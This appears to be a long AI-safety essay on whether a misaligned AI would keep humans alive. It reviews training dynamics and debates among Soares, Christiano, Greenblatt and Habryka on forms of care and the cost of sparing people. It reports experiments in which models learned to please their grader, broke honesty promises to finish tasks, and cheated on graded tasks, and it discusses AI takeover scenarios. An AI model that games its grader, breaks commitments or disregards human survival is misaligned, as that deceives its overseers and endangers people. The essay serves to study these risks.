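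The essay cites research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a trained network that can do most of what the whole network does. When researchers remove the rest of the network and retrain such a part from its original starting point, it does well, but it seems to do much worse from a new random starting point, because training doesn't find the good settings that still exist.

The essay compares training to water running downhill. Two craters can be equally deep and have the same shape at the bottom, but if a long valley leads into one, that crater will collect far more water. Similarly, training is much more likely to build a structure if each part is useful as soon as it appears.

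This effect could be large. Suppose a structure needs 20 yes-or-no settings to be right. A search that gets no credit until all 20 are right will need about a million random attempts, while one that gets credit for each setting separately will need about 40. Both searches end with the same structure, so the description length is the same in both cases.

Simon-Pepin Lehalleur, who works on singular learning theory, replied that the essay seems compatible with the theory as researchers now use it. The essay contradicts the naive view that gradient descent is Bayesian sampling, but Lehalleur doesn't think anyone has held that view for a long time, except about toy models. Lehalleur also thought the essay left open the possibility that different training paths lead to very different parameter settings but much the same functions. If that is right, the sampling picture could still predict a network's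 behaviour fairly well.

The goals we should expect an AI to have depend a good deal on whether the path training takes affects the result. Carlsmith points out that if the path made no difference and training selected very hard for simplicity, we should expect an AI to end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions. An AI could come to care about people in small steps, since being slightly more considerate often earns a slightly better score, but it is hard to see what would reward the first step towards wanting hydrogen. Most possible goals are strange, and the same is true of many of them. Unfortunately, an AI may come to want approval or a high score just as easily as it comes to care about people.

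### Short in which language?

Carlsmith says that people who call a network's solution simple may mean either that a programmer could rewrite it as a short program in a language such as Python, or that the network uses few of its parameters for it. He prefers the second meaning because training has to use parameters sparingly. Another option is to count only the parameters or bits that a solution needs beyond what the network has already learned.

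A concern for people adds very different amounts of complexity under these three measures. A Python program would have to define a person from scratch, which could take thousands of bits or more. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit for network parameters by assuming that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the network.

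But a capable AI has to understand honesty anyway, so the only added complexity is in connecting the concept to what the AI pursues, as in Soares's correction of Fernandez's figure. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, each of which could become a goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, the label takes up a twenty-billionth of the network.

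He concludes that goals probably differ very little in simplicity. How much a small difference matters depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. Under a simplicity prior, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits to specify is about a quadrillion times more likely. But if the share of the network that a goal takes up is what matters, a difference of 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible. Experiments on simple functions give some support to the simplicity prior, but it is far from clear that they apply to a goal that reuses parts the network already has.

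The concept of a person is also unlikely to need all 50 bits. Efficient codes give common things short labels, as Morse code does by using a single dot for the letter E. A concept among the thousand most used would need only about 10 bits. So in a model that has learned from human writing, a goal about people might well take fewer bits to specify than most goals unrelated to them. This counts against indifference, but it doesn't show whether the AI would want people to live, to obey it, or to serve as its puppets.

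Two experiments suggest that what is simple for a language model can be quite different from what is simple in Python. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and the model became immoral in general. It suggested that a bored user try taking random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In the second experiment, researchers trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds, and it began to express 19th-century views about women.

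A Python programmer would find it much easier to write out a list of old bird names than to simulate a person from the 19th century. But for a model that can already imitate such people, it is apparently easier to imitate one than to learn the list. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky was among those who thought this might be very good news. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might have the opposite effect, though a few badly chosen examples could then undo it.

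### Whether separately trained networks turn out alike

Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. A popular summary of the book's case draws the training data as one shape and the AI as a larger, stranger shape that covers it. On this argument, developers can't know which shape they will get, because many strange shapes would cover the data equally well. Zack M. Davis, who accepts that superintelligence could well kill everyone, objects that this ignores the bias of deep networks towards simple functions. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be dangerous.

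Davis cites two findings that suggest training is more regular than people might have guessed twenty years ago. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues found that a continuous path usually connects the settings of one trained network to those of another without the error rising much along the way. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data can represent things so similarly that one network can use another's representations without further training.

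The obvious counterexample is the adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that a person can't see the difference but a network classifies it as something absurd. In an earlier essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis took these images as a sign of how little we understand these systems. We may think we have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned some "squiggly alien set" of images that includes most photographs of birds.

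However, a network that is fooled by adversarial examples hasn't necessarily learned something arbitrary. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images whose labels matched only patterns that people can't see or would consider meaningless, and it did well on ordinary images. As they explain in *Discussion and Author Responses*, it would have failed if the patterns were just quirks of one network, so they must be real regularities in the data. Davis concludes that the network learned what was in the data, which people hadn't known was there.

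Defenders of the book answered that this is not reassuring, because if developers can't tell which regularities are in their data, the simplest function that fits it may still look bizarre to them and be lethal. Davis largely accepts this, and thinks the book's side should say that nobody knows which data would produce the behaviour we want. Davis also expects the problem to get worse as AIs learn more from reinforcement learning and from data that other AIs write too fast for people to check.

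It still matters which of them is right. If training is chaotic, a 50% chance of incidental care means about half of all training runs would produce it. If training is regular, the same 50% describes our uncertainty, and similar runs would nearly all produce care or nearly all fail to. Developers could then learn something about a powerful AI by studying weaker ones trained the same way, but they couldn't count on one of several similar AIs happening to care about humans. The findings Davis cites are about representations and errors, so they don't show whether goals are equally regular.

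### What reinforcement learning selects

The results so far mostly concern networks that learn to reproduce data. For reinforcement learning, Redwood Research proposes the behavioural selection model, in which training favours a motivation to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the motivation selected. The result also depends on how likely each motivation was to begin with. This is much like updating a prior on evidence.

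Even a small disadvantage can matter if training goes on long enough. Suppose that attempts in which an AI shows concern for people earn 99% as much reward as other attempts, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of concern by that ratio. After 1,000 rounds, the odds will have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. If the ratio is 99.9%, they will have fallen by a factor of less than three. A good deal therefore depends on whether Christiano is right that tiny amounts of kindness would rarely reduce an AI's reward in training.

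A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under selection. Its main term is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose half of an AI's attempts are considerate, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. If only successful attempts shape the next round, considerate ones will make up 54.5% of it. If the success rates were swapped, they would make up 45.5%.

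The study first tests this on a table of probabilities instead of a language model, with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden measure of quality determines the reward. The trait is correlated with quality but never affects the reward. As the equation predicts, the trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative.

Care for people could spread in this way if considerate attempts also tend to be good ones. That is likely in conversations with users, but less likely in automatically scored programming tasks, where the AI may do better by ignoring anything the score doesn't measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures, which the researchers have checked against several kinds of reinforcement learning.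 They think measurements provide a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

### Learning to please the grader

Here, a reward-seeker is a model that works out what its grader rewards and does that. The grader is the process, usually automatic, that scores the model's answers. Since graders usually reward what developers want, a reward-seeker can behave identically throughout training to a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

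To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader and not the users.

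Højmark and colleagues had to set the two parties against each other because models tended to carry preferences over from one party to another. For example, one model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The contrasting documents solved this problem, and in simple Python tasks the researchers used them to correctly identify whom each of three test models had learned to please.

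Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more and more as reinforcement learning continued, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about two in the early version and by about 68 in the late one.

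This is the most direct evidence yet that reinforcement learning can move a model away from its developers' intentions and towards its score. An AI that cared only about its score would be indifferent to human survival, and would be the most dangerous kind of reward-seeker if it could take control of the grading. The late version's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, but that doesn't show it had no other motives. The experiments concerned coding style and promises, with no lives at stake.

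The trend may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or that doing so takes more reinforcement learning than Olmo had.

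*Physics of RL* offers one possible explanation, a mathematical model of how reward-seeking could spread. In the model, the AI can succeed in each training environment either by thinking about what the grader wants, which is reward-seeking, or by using a skill specific to that environment. Reward-seeking can be useful in every environment, so when it succeeds in one, it is strengthened in the others too. This advantage grows as the environments become more varied, and with enough variety reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

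The model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that is thinking about the grader. Its author considers this second assumption unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

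Instead of thinking about the grader in every environment, an AI could ask what the person who set the task would want, and this single habit would also cover thousands of tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that do as well as possible in training, and that some training techniques can help well-meaning motivations do almost as well. When two motivations earn the same reward, selection doesn't favor either, so the outcome depends on which was stronger at the start. But when graders make mistakes, the reward-seeker has the advantage.

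### Where reinforcement learning starts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the AI tries, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a motivation that drives most of an AI's attempts before reinforcement learning gets most of the reinforcement. Concerns that a model picks up from human writing therefore have a head start, provided they don't lower its score.

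The head start may survive even when training goes badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It misbehaved on such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

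In Evans's experiments, by contrast, one bad habit spread to the models' behavior in general. A general change of character was apparently the easiest solution there, while Hacker Opus learned a rule that applied mainly to graded tasks. Nobody predicted both results from description lengths. Anyone who confidently claims that indifference is the simplest thing for a trained AI to learn would have to explain why the simplest solution was broad in one case and narrow in the other.

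Work on simpler agents may eventually make such predictions possible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It identifies salient features of the environment as an important influence on what the agents pursue there. People are salient in nearly everything a language model reads, but much less so in a programming exercise with an automatic grader.

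### Consequences for the lottery and the count

Bensinger's lottery draws plans, whereas training selects settings for a network that then produces plans. Training also evaluates those settings using data and scores, not by success at something like whole-brain emulation. So the evidence that networks favour simple functions doesn't support a prior that favours plans that are short when written in Python. An AI might produce a long plan full of ordinary human precautions more easily than a short and ruthless one, because its training data contains so many plans like that long one.

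Reinforcement learning restores some of the force of Bensinger's argument. If developers reward an AI only for finishing hard tasks, its way of choosing plans could come to resemble Turner's pure-success function, which gives no weight to human deaths. The late version of o3 moved in that direction when it believed its grader rewarded finishing regardless of the consequences. This danger comes from how developers score AIs and depends little on how long the plans are.

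The counting argument's most extreme odds, such as one in 2<sup>10,000</sup>, don't fit how training works. Training favours functions that many parameter settings compute and that it can reach by small, useful steps, and a model that has read human writing may need few extra bits for a goal about people. But Byrnes is still right that where caring and indifferent AIs would earn the same score, training gives us little reason to expect one over the other, beyond what the model learned from human writing and whatever happened to correlate with success.

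Højmark's method could test this more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader penalises harm to bystanders, and another that its grader ignores such harm. They could then give both copies a task that is easier to finish if someone gets hurt. A model that cared about people would avoid the harm even if it believed the grader would ignore it. Repeating the test on later versions would show whether that care was weakening.

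## Which kinds of care would keep people alive

In his main reply to Christiano, in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares accepts that living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in exactly the right way. But he doubts that an AI would care about them in that way.

Christiano defines kindness in terms of the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. He also thinks the definition leaves so much unspecified that an AI could meet it and still do humans no good.

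In a 2023 question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky argues that a tiny amount of care is about as hard to produce as full care. He compares an AI that cares a tiny bit to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if keeping people alive requires a full understanding of what is good for them, but less well if something much simpler would do, such as leaving them alone.

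### What the definition leaves open

An AI might have a strange idea of who counts as an agent. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that counts nearly all life forms equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. A commenter on the notes by Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a milder case, in which the AI cares about humans but no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Protecting everything the AI cared about would then take far more resources than protecting only people. Greenblatt finds it natural that an AI would care more about human preferences, but he accepts the point.

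It is also unclear what counts as a person's preferences. They could be momentary urges, the goals the person would state if asked, or the goals they would write down after thinking for an hour and talking with friends. Soares mentions that some teenagers with foolish philosophies would commit to them permanently if they could. A baby is an even harder case, because it isn't obvious whether satisfying its preferences includes making it grow up.

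Soares would want an AI to aim for something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He expects a superintelligence could work this out, but he considers it one option among many and doesn't see why an AI's care would aim at it.

Even an AI that knew people's preferences could satisfy them in very different ways. It might grant any wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, so humanity would end the first time someone wished for it to end. It might keep people apart so that they can't kill each other, but let all but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives with their own wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that satisfies people's desires for spite and vengeance as well as love, and one that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of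 years.

They offer these as examples, not predictions. Most are grim, but in most of them people are still alive. The list therefore gives much more support to the claim that a little care wouldn't lead to a good future than to the claim that everyone would die.

Soares guesses that there are so many ways to care about the preferences of weak agents that an AI would probably end up with one that leaves people dead, rather than one that warps them. Like other counting arguments, this one doesn't show how likely training is to produce each form of care. The human writing that models learn from describes ordinary helpfulness far more often than unusual forms of care, such as building paradises for worms.

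### Improved copies

Soares predicts that an AI would replace humans with improved imitations. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains this by comparing the AI to people who decide to preserve the environment. They might well change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting nature to their own taste. An AI that treated humanity the same way would end up with an imitation of us.

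Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's preferences would affect one another. Even devoted conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, and might at least want an anaesthetic for animals that insect larvae eat alive. An AI that liked preserving humans would probably want to change them in some ways too.

Even if keeping people alive took very few resources, an AI might not do it, because it may prefer a similar option that takes the same amount. Soares, for example, might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests that an AI might even settle for an imitation of people that takes fewer resources, as someone who wants a pet can make do with a plush toy.

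*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formula that seems to point the other way. In its model, humans and an AI reach an agreement, and the AI gives a weight α to how well humans do. Suppose the AI really cares about a proxy, and only a share ψ of the proxy reflects how humans are doing, while the rest is constant. The AI then makes the same agreement as one that cares about humans directly with a weight of

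αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α is 1% and ψ is one half, this comes to about 0.5%. A bad proxy has the same effect as weaker care, and weak care may be enough to keep people alive.

However, this result requires the rest of the proxy to stay constant whatever the AI does. Suppose instead that the rest measures expressions of approval. If the AI leaves people alone, human welfare and approval both score 1. If it replaces them with enthusiastic puppets, human welfare scores 0 and approval scores 10. The AI will then prefer the puppets if ψ is below 0.9. If the two options use the same resources, α makes no difference, so an AI that cares a great deal about this proxy is no safer than one that cares a little. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how Soares could be right that the form of care matters more than the amount.

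Copies can't satisfy concern for particular individuals the way they can satisfy a liking for a kind of thing. Someone in the discussion with Christiano likes chickens, wishes them well and loathes factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. A person with that attitude could still be unwilling to kill the chickens alive today. An AI with the same attitude to humans might let everyone now alive live out their lives but see no need for another generation.

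A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs that learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it would treat a species of octopus people just as well. It would leave humans alone because they are already here, so it wouldn't replace them with a better version of humanity.

Another commenter accepts that people care in this way about their friends, and that few would rebuild a friend to suit their own taste even if they could. But the commenter thinks this kind of care took many generations to develop, during which people who were cared for badly objected and had the power to change how they were treated. Chatbot users object to bad answers, and their objections influence training, but nobody can give an AI feedback on how it treats people who are completely in its power.

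### Whether care would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that an AI's concern for existing people would last even if it began with some. He expects that concern to change as the AI thinks harder about what it values and replaces its early concepts with better ones. Someone in a pre-modern society might have found it odd that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people did nothing for them because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become callous. Habryka thinks concepts such as "agent" and "preference" may turn out to be similarly confused.

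If an AI still valued something human-like, Habryka expects it to prefer an idealised version to the people who exist. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text. He also thinks he himself would probably end up giving beings who are already alive no more weight than others who could exist.

Christiano doesn't believe humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had enough time to think. Greenblatt says Habryka's view seems to imply that humans, on reflection, would choose to cause human extinction and use the resources for something else. He finds this implausible. He might accept being replaced by something better himself, but he would still want to keep alive anyone who wanted to live.

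Another participant argues that an AI with any kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and steer it towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answers that the AI wouldn't find the process horrifying, though we would. He was horrified to see people reason their way to the view that only pleasure matters, but they weren't horrified themselves.

Habryka is right that we could learn little about how we would fare from an AI's approval of its own reflection. But his argument applies to reflection in general, including by humans, so it is hard to accept for AIs without also expecting reflection to make most humans willing to replace one another. An AI could also reflect on whether to keep its commitments to beings who reflect more slowly. Nobody knows whether that would preserve its care or remove it.

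### Listening to the creature

Christiano's answer to most of these examples is that a normal person who is trying to help a creature will try something else if the creature hates the proposed help. He thinks some utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, might go ahead anyway, but that most people would ask first. Humans can tell an AI that they don't want it to kill them or replace them with better versions. In practice, respecting someone's preferences often involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and Christiano doesn't think an AI needs a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

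Soares replies that the creatures might never object. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so people might agree to every step in a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start.

This danger is real, but it differs from the one Christiano was answering. An AI that stops when people object might still lead them somewhere bad by small steps, but it wouldn't kill them all against their will. One commenter adds that someone afraid of harming aliens by giving them power or wisdom could leave them alone. If an AI did the same with people, they would be protected from its mistakes but could still be harmed by their own.

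In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith explains why this kind of care differs from a taste for human-like things. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips.) Niceness, in his view, involves responding directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. A powerful utilitarian without this trait would have much the same reason as Clippy to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Carlsmith is describing human niceness and doesn't argue that AIs will share it.

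### Humans and a weaker species

Both sides test their views by imagining that humans are the powerful ones. In Christiano's version, humans meet weaker, very strange aliens who can communicate clearly and have preferences about as coherent as ours. Humans have no reason to kill them. Before the humans arrive, one alien hopes they will let its species carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another predicts that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way as bad as murder.

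Soares thinks humans wouldn't simply grant the aliens' wishes or leave them to mature. He guesses that we would teach them the meaning of friendship, and he thinks we would find it hard to give them power and wisdom in a way that went well by their own standards. He may be right about both, but the aliens would survive being taught friendship against their will. The second alien's prediction comes true only if humans keep teaching them after hearing from the aliens that the lessons are as bad as death.

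Greenblatt asked whether humans would do something as bad as killing to aliens who wanted to keep their planet. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines a harder case, a planet of conscious beings whose conventional moral view is that the best future is to build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser and let it turn everyone into paperclips, including the children. The children would grow up to want other things if raised differently. The adults would object strongly to any interference and wouldn't accept a large supply of paperclips elsewhere instead. The commenter predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention.

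Carlsmith considers peaceful paperclippers, who spend their resources on paperclips but don't make anyone suffer. He thinks a nice visitor should mostly leave them alone, even if the visitor finds paperclips pointless. He contrasts them with the aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, who eat their own conscious children. Humans in the story decide to intervene by force. Carlsmith says people often justify crossing a boundary to stop someone from violating another boundary inside it, but not usually just to stop their neighbours from wasting resources.

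The paperclip planet is therefore closer to the child-eating aliens than to the peaceful paperclippers, because the children would die for a goal they might not share. But the people who intervene would be trying to keep the children alive, and someone who wants to stop a killing has no reason to kill everyone involved unless nothing else would work. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans also look for ways to preserve the aliens' culture.

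An AI with similar concerns might still interfere with humans a great deal. For example, it might close our factory farms whether or not we agreed. Soares is probably right that human-like care would come with a tendency to meddle, but his examples give little reason to expect that an AI with such care would find killing people an acceptable way to do so. One commenter on the paperclip example had a less comforting intuition and would be willing to upload aliens without their consent to make room for many more minds.

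### Care that harms

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks an AI could kill all humans while pursuing any of several goals on Earth, such as growing the economy, saving the ecosystem, curing cancer, maximising obedience to the law, or creating lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. All of these sound like things developers might reward. Greenblatt replies that an AI could keep people alive with little effort while it did something destructive with the Earth. But that helps only if the AI also has a reason to keep them alive.

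A mixture of desires could be worse than indifference. Another participant in the discussion with Christiano might prefer, for purely selfish reasons, that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than make humanity live with the combined result of its desires. The participant worried that readers who heard about slight kindness would imagine a small utopia.

Greenblatt considers two ways an AI could come to want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and thinks both are unlikely. The first is a fixation on humans left over from training. He expects that an AI that reflected on this fixation would replace it with something less specific. For instance, an AI that wanted grateful users might decide that newly made ones would do just as well. It would then have no motive to alter existing people or to spare them.

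The other possibility is that some outside party gives the AI a reason to hurt people. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to do this to a powerless group, except to carry out a threat. Christiano adds that AIs are much less likely than humans to be spiteful, because spite doesn't seem to benefit an AI in training. The participant who feared a mixture of desires replied that an AI might learn spite by competing with other AIs, or from an attempt to teach it a sense of justice. Developers do train some systems against each other, so training could produce spite, but nobody in the exchange pointed to a case where it had.

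### Whether uploading counts as death

People who agree about what an AI would do can still disagree about whether that counts as killing everyone. For example, an AI with a slight preference for keeping people might scan their brains and run the scans as computer programs, which is known as uploading. It might instead store the scans and never run them.

Greenblatt defines death broadly. He includes any change an AI makes to someone without their informed consent if they would consider it as bad as dying, or if it turns them into an extremely different person. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count them all as dead. He counts an uploaded person as dead only if they didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection.

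Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would consider themselves dead if industry destroyed their bodies and a copy of their brain later ran in a simulation. He also thinks an AI would be killing us if it replaced us with an optimised imitation. But he wouldn't say that humanity had died if an AI confined humans to the solar system with primitive technology. Christiano partly persuaded him that it could be misleading to predict everyone's death without mentioning that an AI might store people's brain states and run them later. By the end of their exchange, Soares had also become somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them.

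Several commenters on Greenblatt's notes doubt that uploading should reassure anyone. One points out that a paused upload is effectively dead unless someone has a reason to restart it. Greenblatt agrees that an upload which never runs again is dead, but he thinks running some uploads would take so few resources that any motive would be enough. Another commenter expects many people to find uploading more frightening than ordinary death, including religious people who hope their souls will live on.

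Consent can also be unclear. One commenter describes an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a basic life in their own bodies, and an upload with a standard of living perhaps a thousand times higher. Most people might choose the upload, but the AI would have set the terms. The commenter doubts that a superintelligence would give much weight to human agency, and suggests it might respect ours the way we respect a tree's.

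Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared about people's preferences would naturally avoid uploading those who regard it as death, unless it had no better option. He expects that keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more resources. The commenter thinks that preserving humans exactly as they are is a very narrow target, even for an AI that is slightly nice. Greenblatt's view is more convincing if the AI cares about what people say they want. If the AI is instead fond of human-like minds, an upload might satisfy it just as well as a living person, whatever that person had said about being uploaded.

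## Whether a small preference would survive very large stakes

An AI that cares about people in a good way will want other things too. It might want people to live but still let them die if keeping them alive meant giving up something it valued more. How likely that is depends on how much it would have to give up to spare people, and on how it weighs a small good against a very large one.

### The cost of sparing people

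Keeping humans alive would mainly slow an AI down. Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that an AI could build up its industry at full speed until it could make shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth in good condition and doing more of the building in space would take longer, but he puts that delay at under three years and probably under one. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks MIRI's view of AI progress would imply only hours or days.

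A delay matters to an AI that wants galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries some of them out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens under the standard model of cosmology. A signal sent today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. The reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year, and the proportion is much the same for slower spacecraft. At that rate, a delay of just under two days loses a trillionth of the volume, a month loses about one part in 60 billion, and five years loses a billionth.

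These figures fit Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth. Greenblatt first estimated that keeping people only as uploads would take closer to a trillionth. When a commenter questioned the gap between the two estimates, he answered that scanning everyone would cause a comparable delay, so uploading might not save much. Upkeep matters little to a patient AI, since by his estimate giving humanity a whole star permanently would take far less than 10<sup>−20</sup> of the total resources.

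The same loss is large when counted in stars. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, so a month's delay would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. He thinks the share usually matters more than the number, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of success by one part in five billion. But that argument applies when waiting improves everything else the civilisation does. Sparing people might improve nothing else, so an AI that wanted as many stars as possible would still have to decide whether people were worth 25 billion of them.

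### The man with $170 billion

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the argument that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would lose that share of its energy if it left a hole for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. That share is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford it.

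Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one count. One of them recalled an earlier version of the argument, in which Bill Gates gives money to causes he has chosen and not to you. Yudkowsky says he meant the analogy narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his having $170 billion.

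The analogy is sound on that reading, but it describes an AI with no interest in people and doesn't show what an AI with a slight interest would do. Yudkowsky himself notes that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky's figure is close to Greenblatt's, but they measure different losses. Yudkowsky's is the share of one star's light that an AI would lose by leaving a hole in its collectors. For an AI with a thousand stars, that would be less than a trillionth of its total light. Greenblatt's is the share of everything the AI will ever reach that it would lose through the delay, so this remains the larger loss however many stars the AI acquires.

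Another commenter under the essay thinks that an AI that cares a little about people may not care enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay $1 for your survival, but once its industry is taking the Earth apart, air, food and a safe place to live are expensive, and $1 won't buy them. Greenblatt's month already includes the time to build shelters, so this objection adds little to it. But the commenter is pointing out that people wouldn't survive if they were just left alone, so the AI would have to act early to keep them alive.

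### Peaches and apples

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks he is wrong to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small percentage of its resources on them. In the commenter's example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and has no special taste for variety, would buy only peaches rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having people around might use every available resource for something it liked more.

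Two formulas show what the disagreement is about. Let *R* be the resources an AI could reach, and *c* the share of *R* it would lose by sparing people. Let *g* be what it has left for everything else, which is *R* if it lets people die and (1 − *c*)*R* if it spares them. Let *s* be 1 if people live and 0 if they don't.

An AI with proportional care might have the utility function

*U* = ln *g* + *ws*,

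where *w* is the weight it gives to people. Because of the logarithm, doubling its resources is worth the same to the AI however much it already has. Sparing people lowers ln *g* by −ln(1 − *c*), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small. The AI therefore spares them if *w* is greater than *c*, whatever *R* is. If the cost is below a billionth, a weight of a billionth is enough. If the AI could also choose how much to spend on people, with the same kind of diminishing returns, it would always spend a fixed share.

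An AI with an absolute preference might instead have the utility function

*U* = *g* + *vs*,

where *v* is a fixed value that it places on people, measured in the same units as its resources. Sparing them now costs *cR*, which grows with everything the AI could reach. It spares them only if *v* is greater than that.

This example compares two AIs for which sparing humans would take one billionth of the available resources. The proportional AI gives people a weight of two billionths, and the absolute AI values them as much as 100 million stars.

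| Galaxies within reach | Cost of sparing people | Most the proportional AI would pay | Most the absolute AI would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 stars | 200 stars | 100 million stars |
| 1 million | 100 million stars | 200 million stars | 100 million stars |
| 20 billion | 2 trillion stars | 4 trillion stars | 100 million stars |

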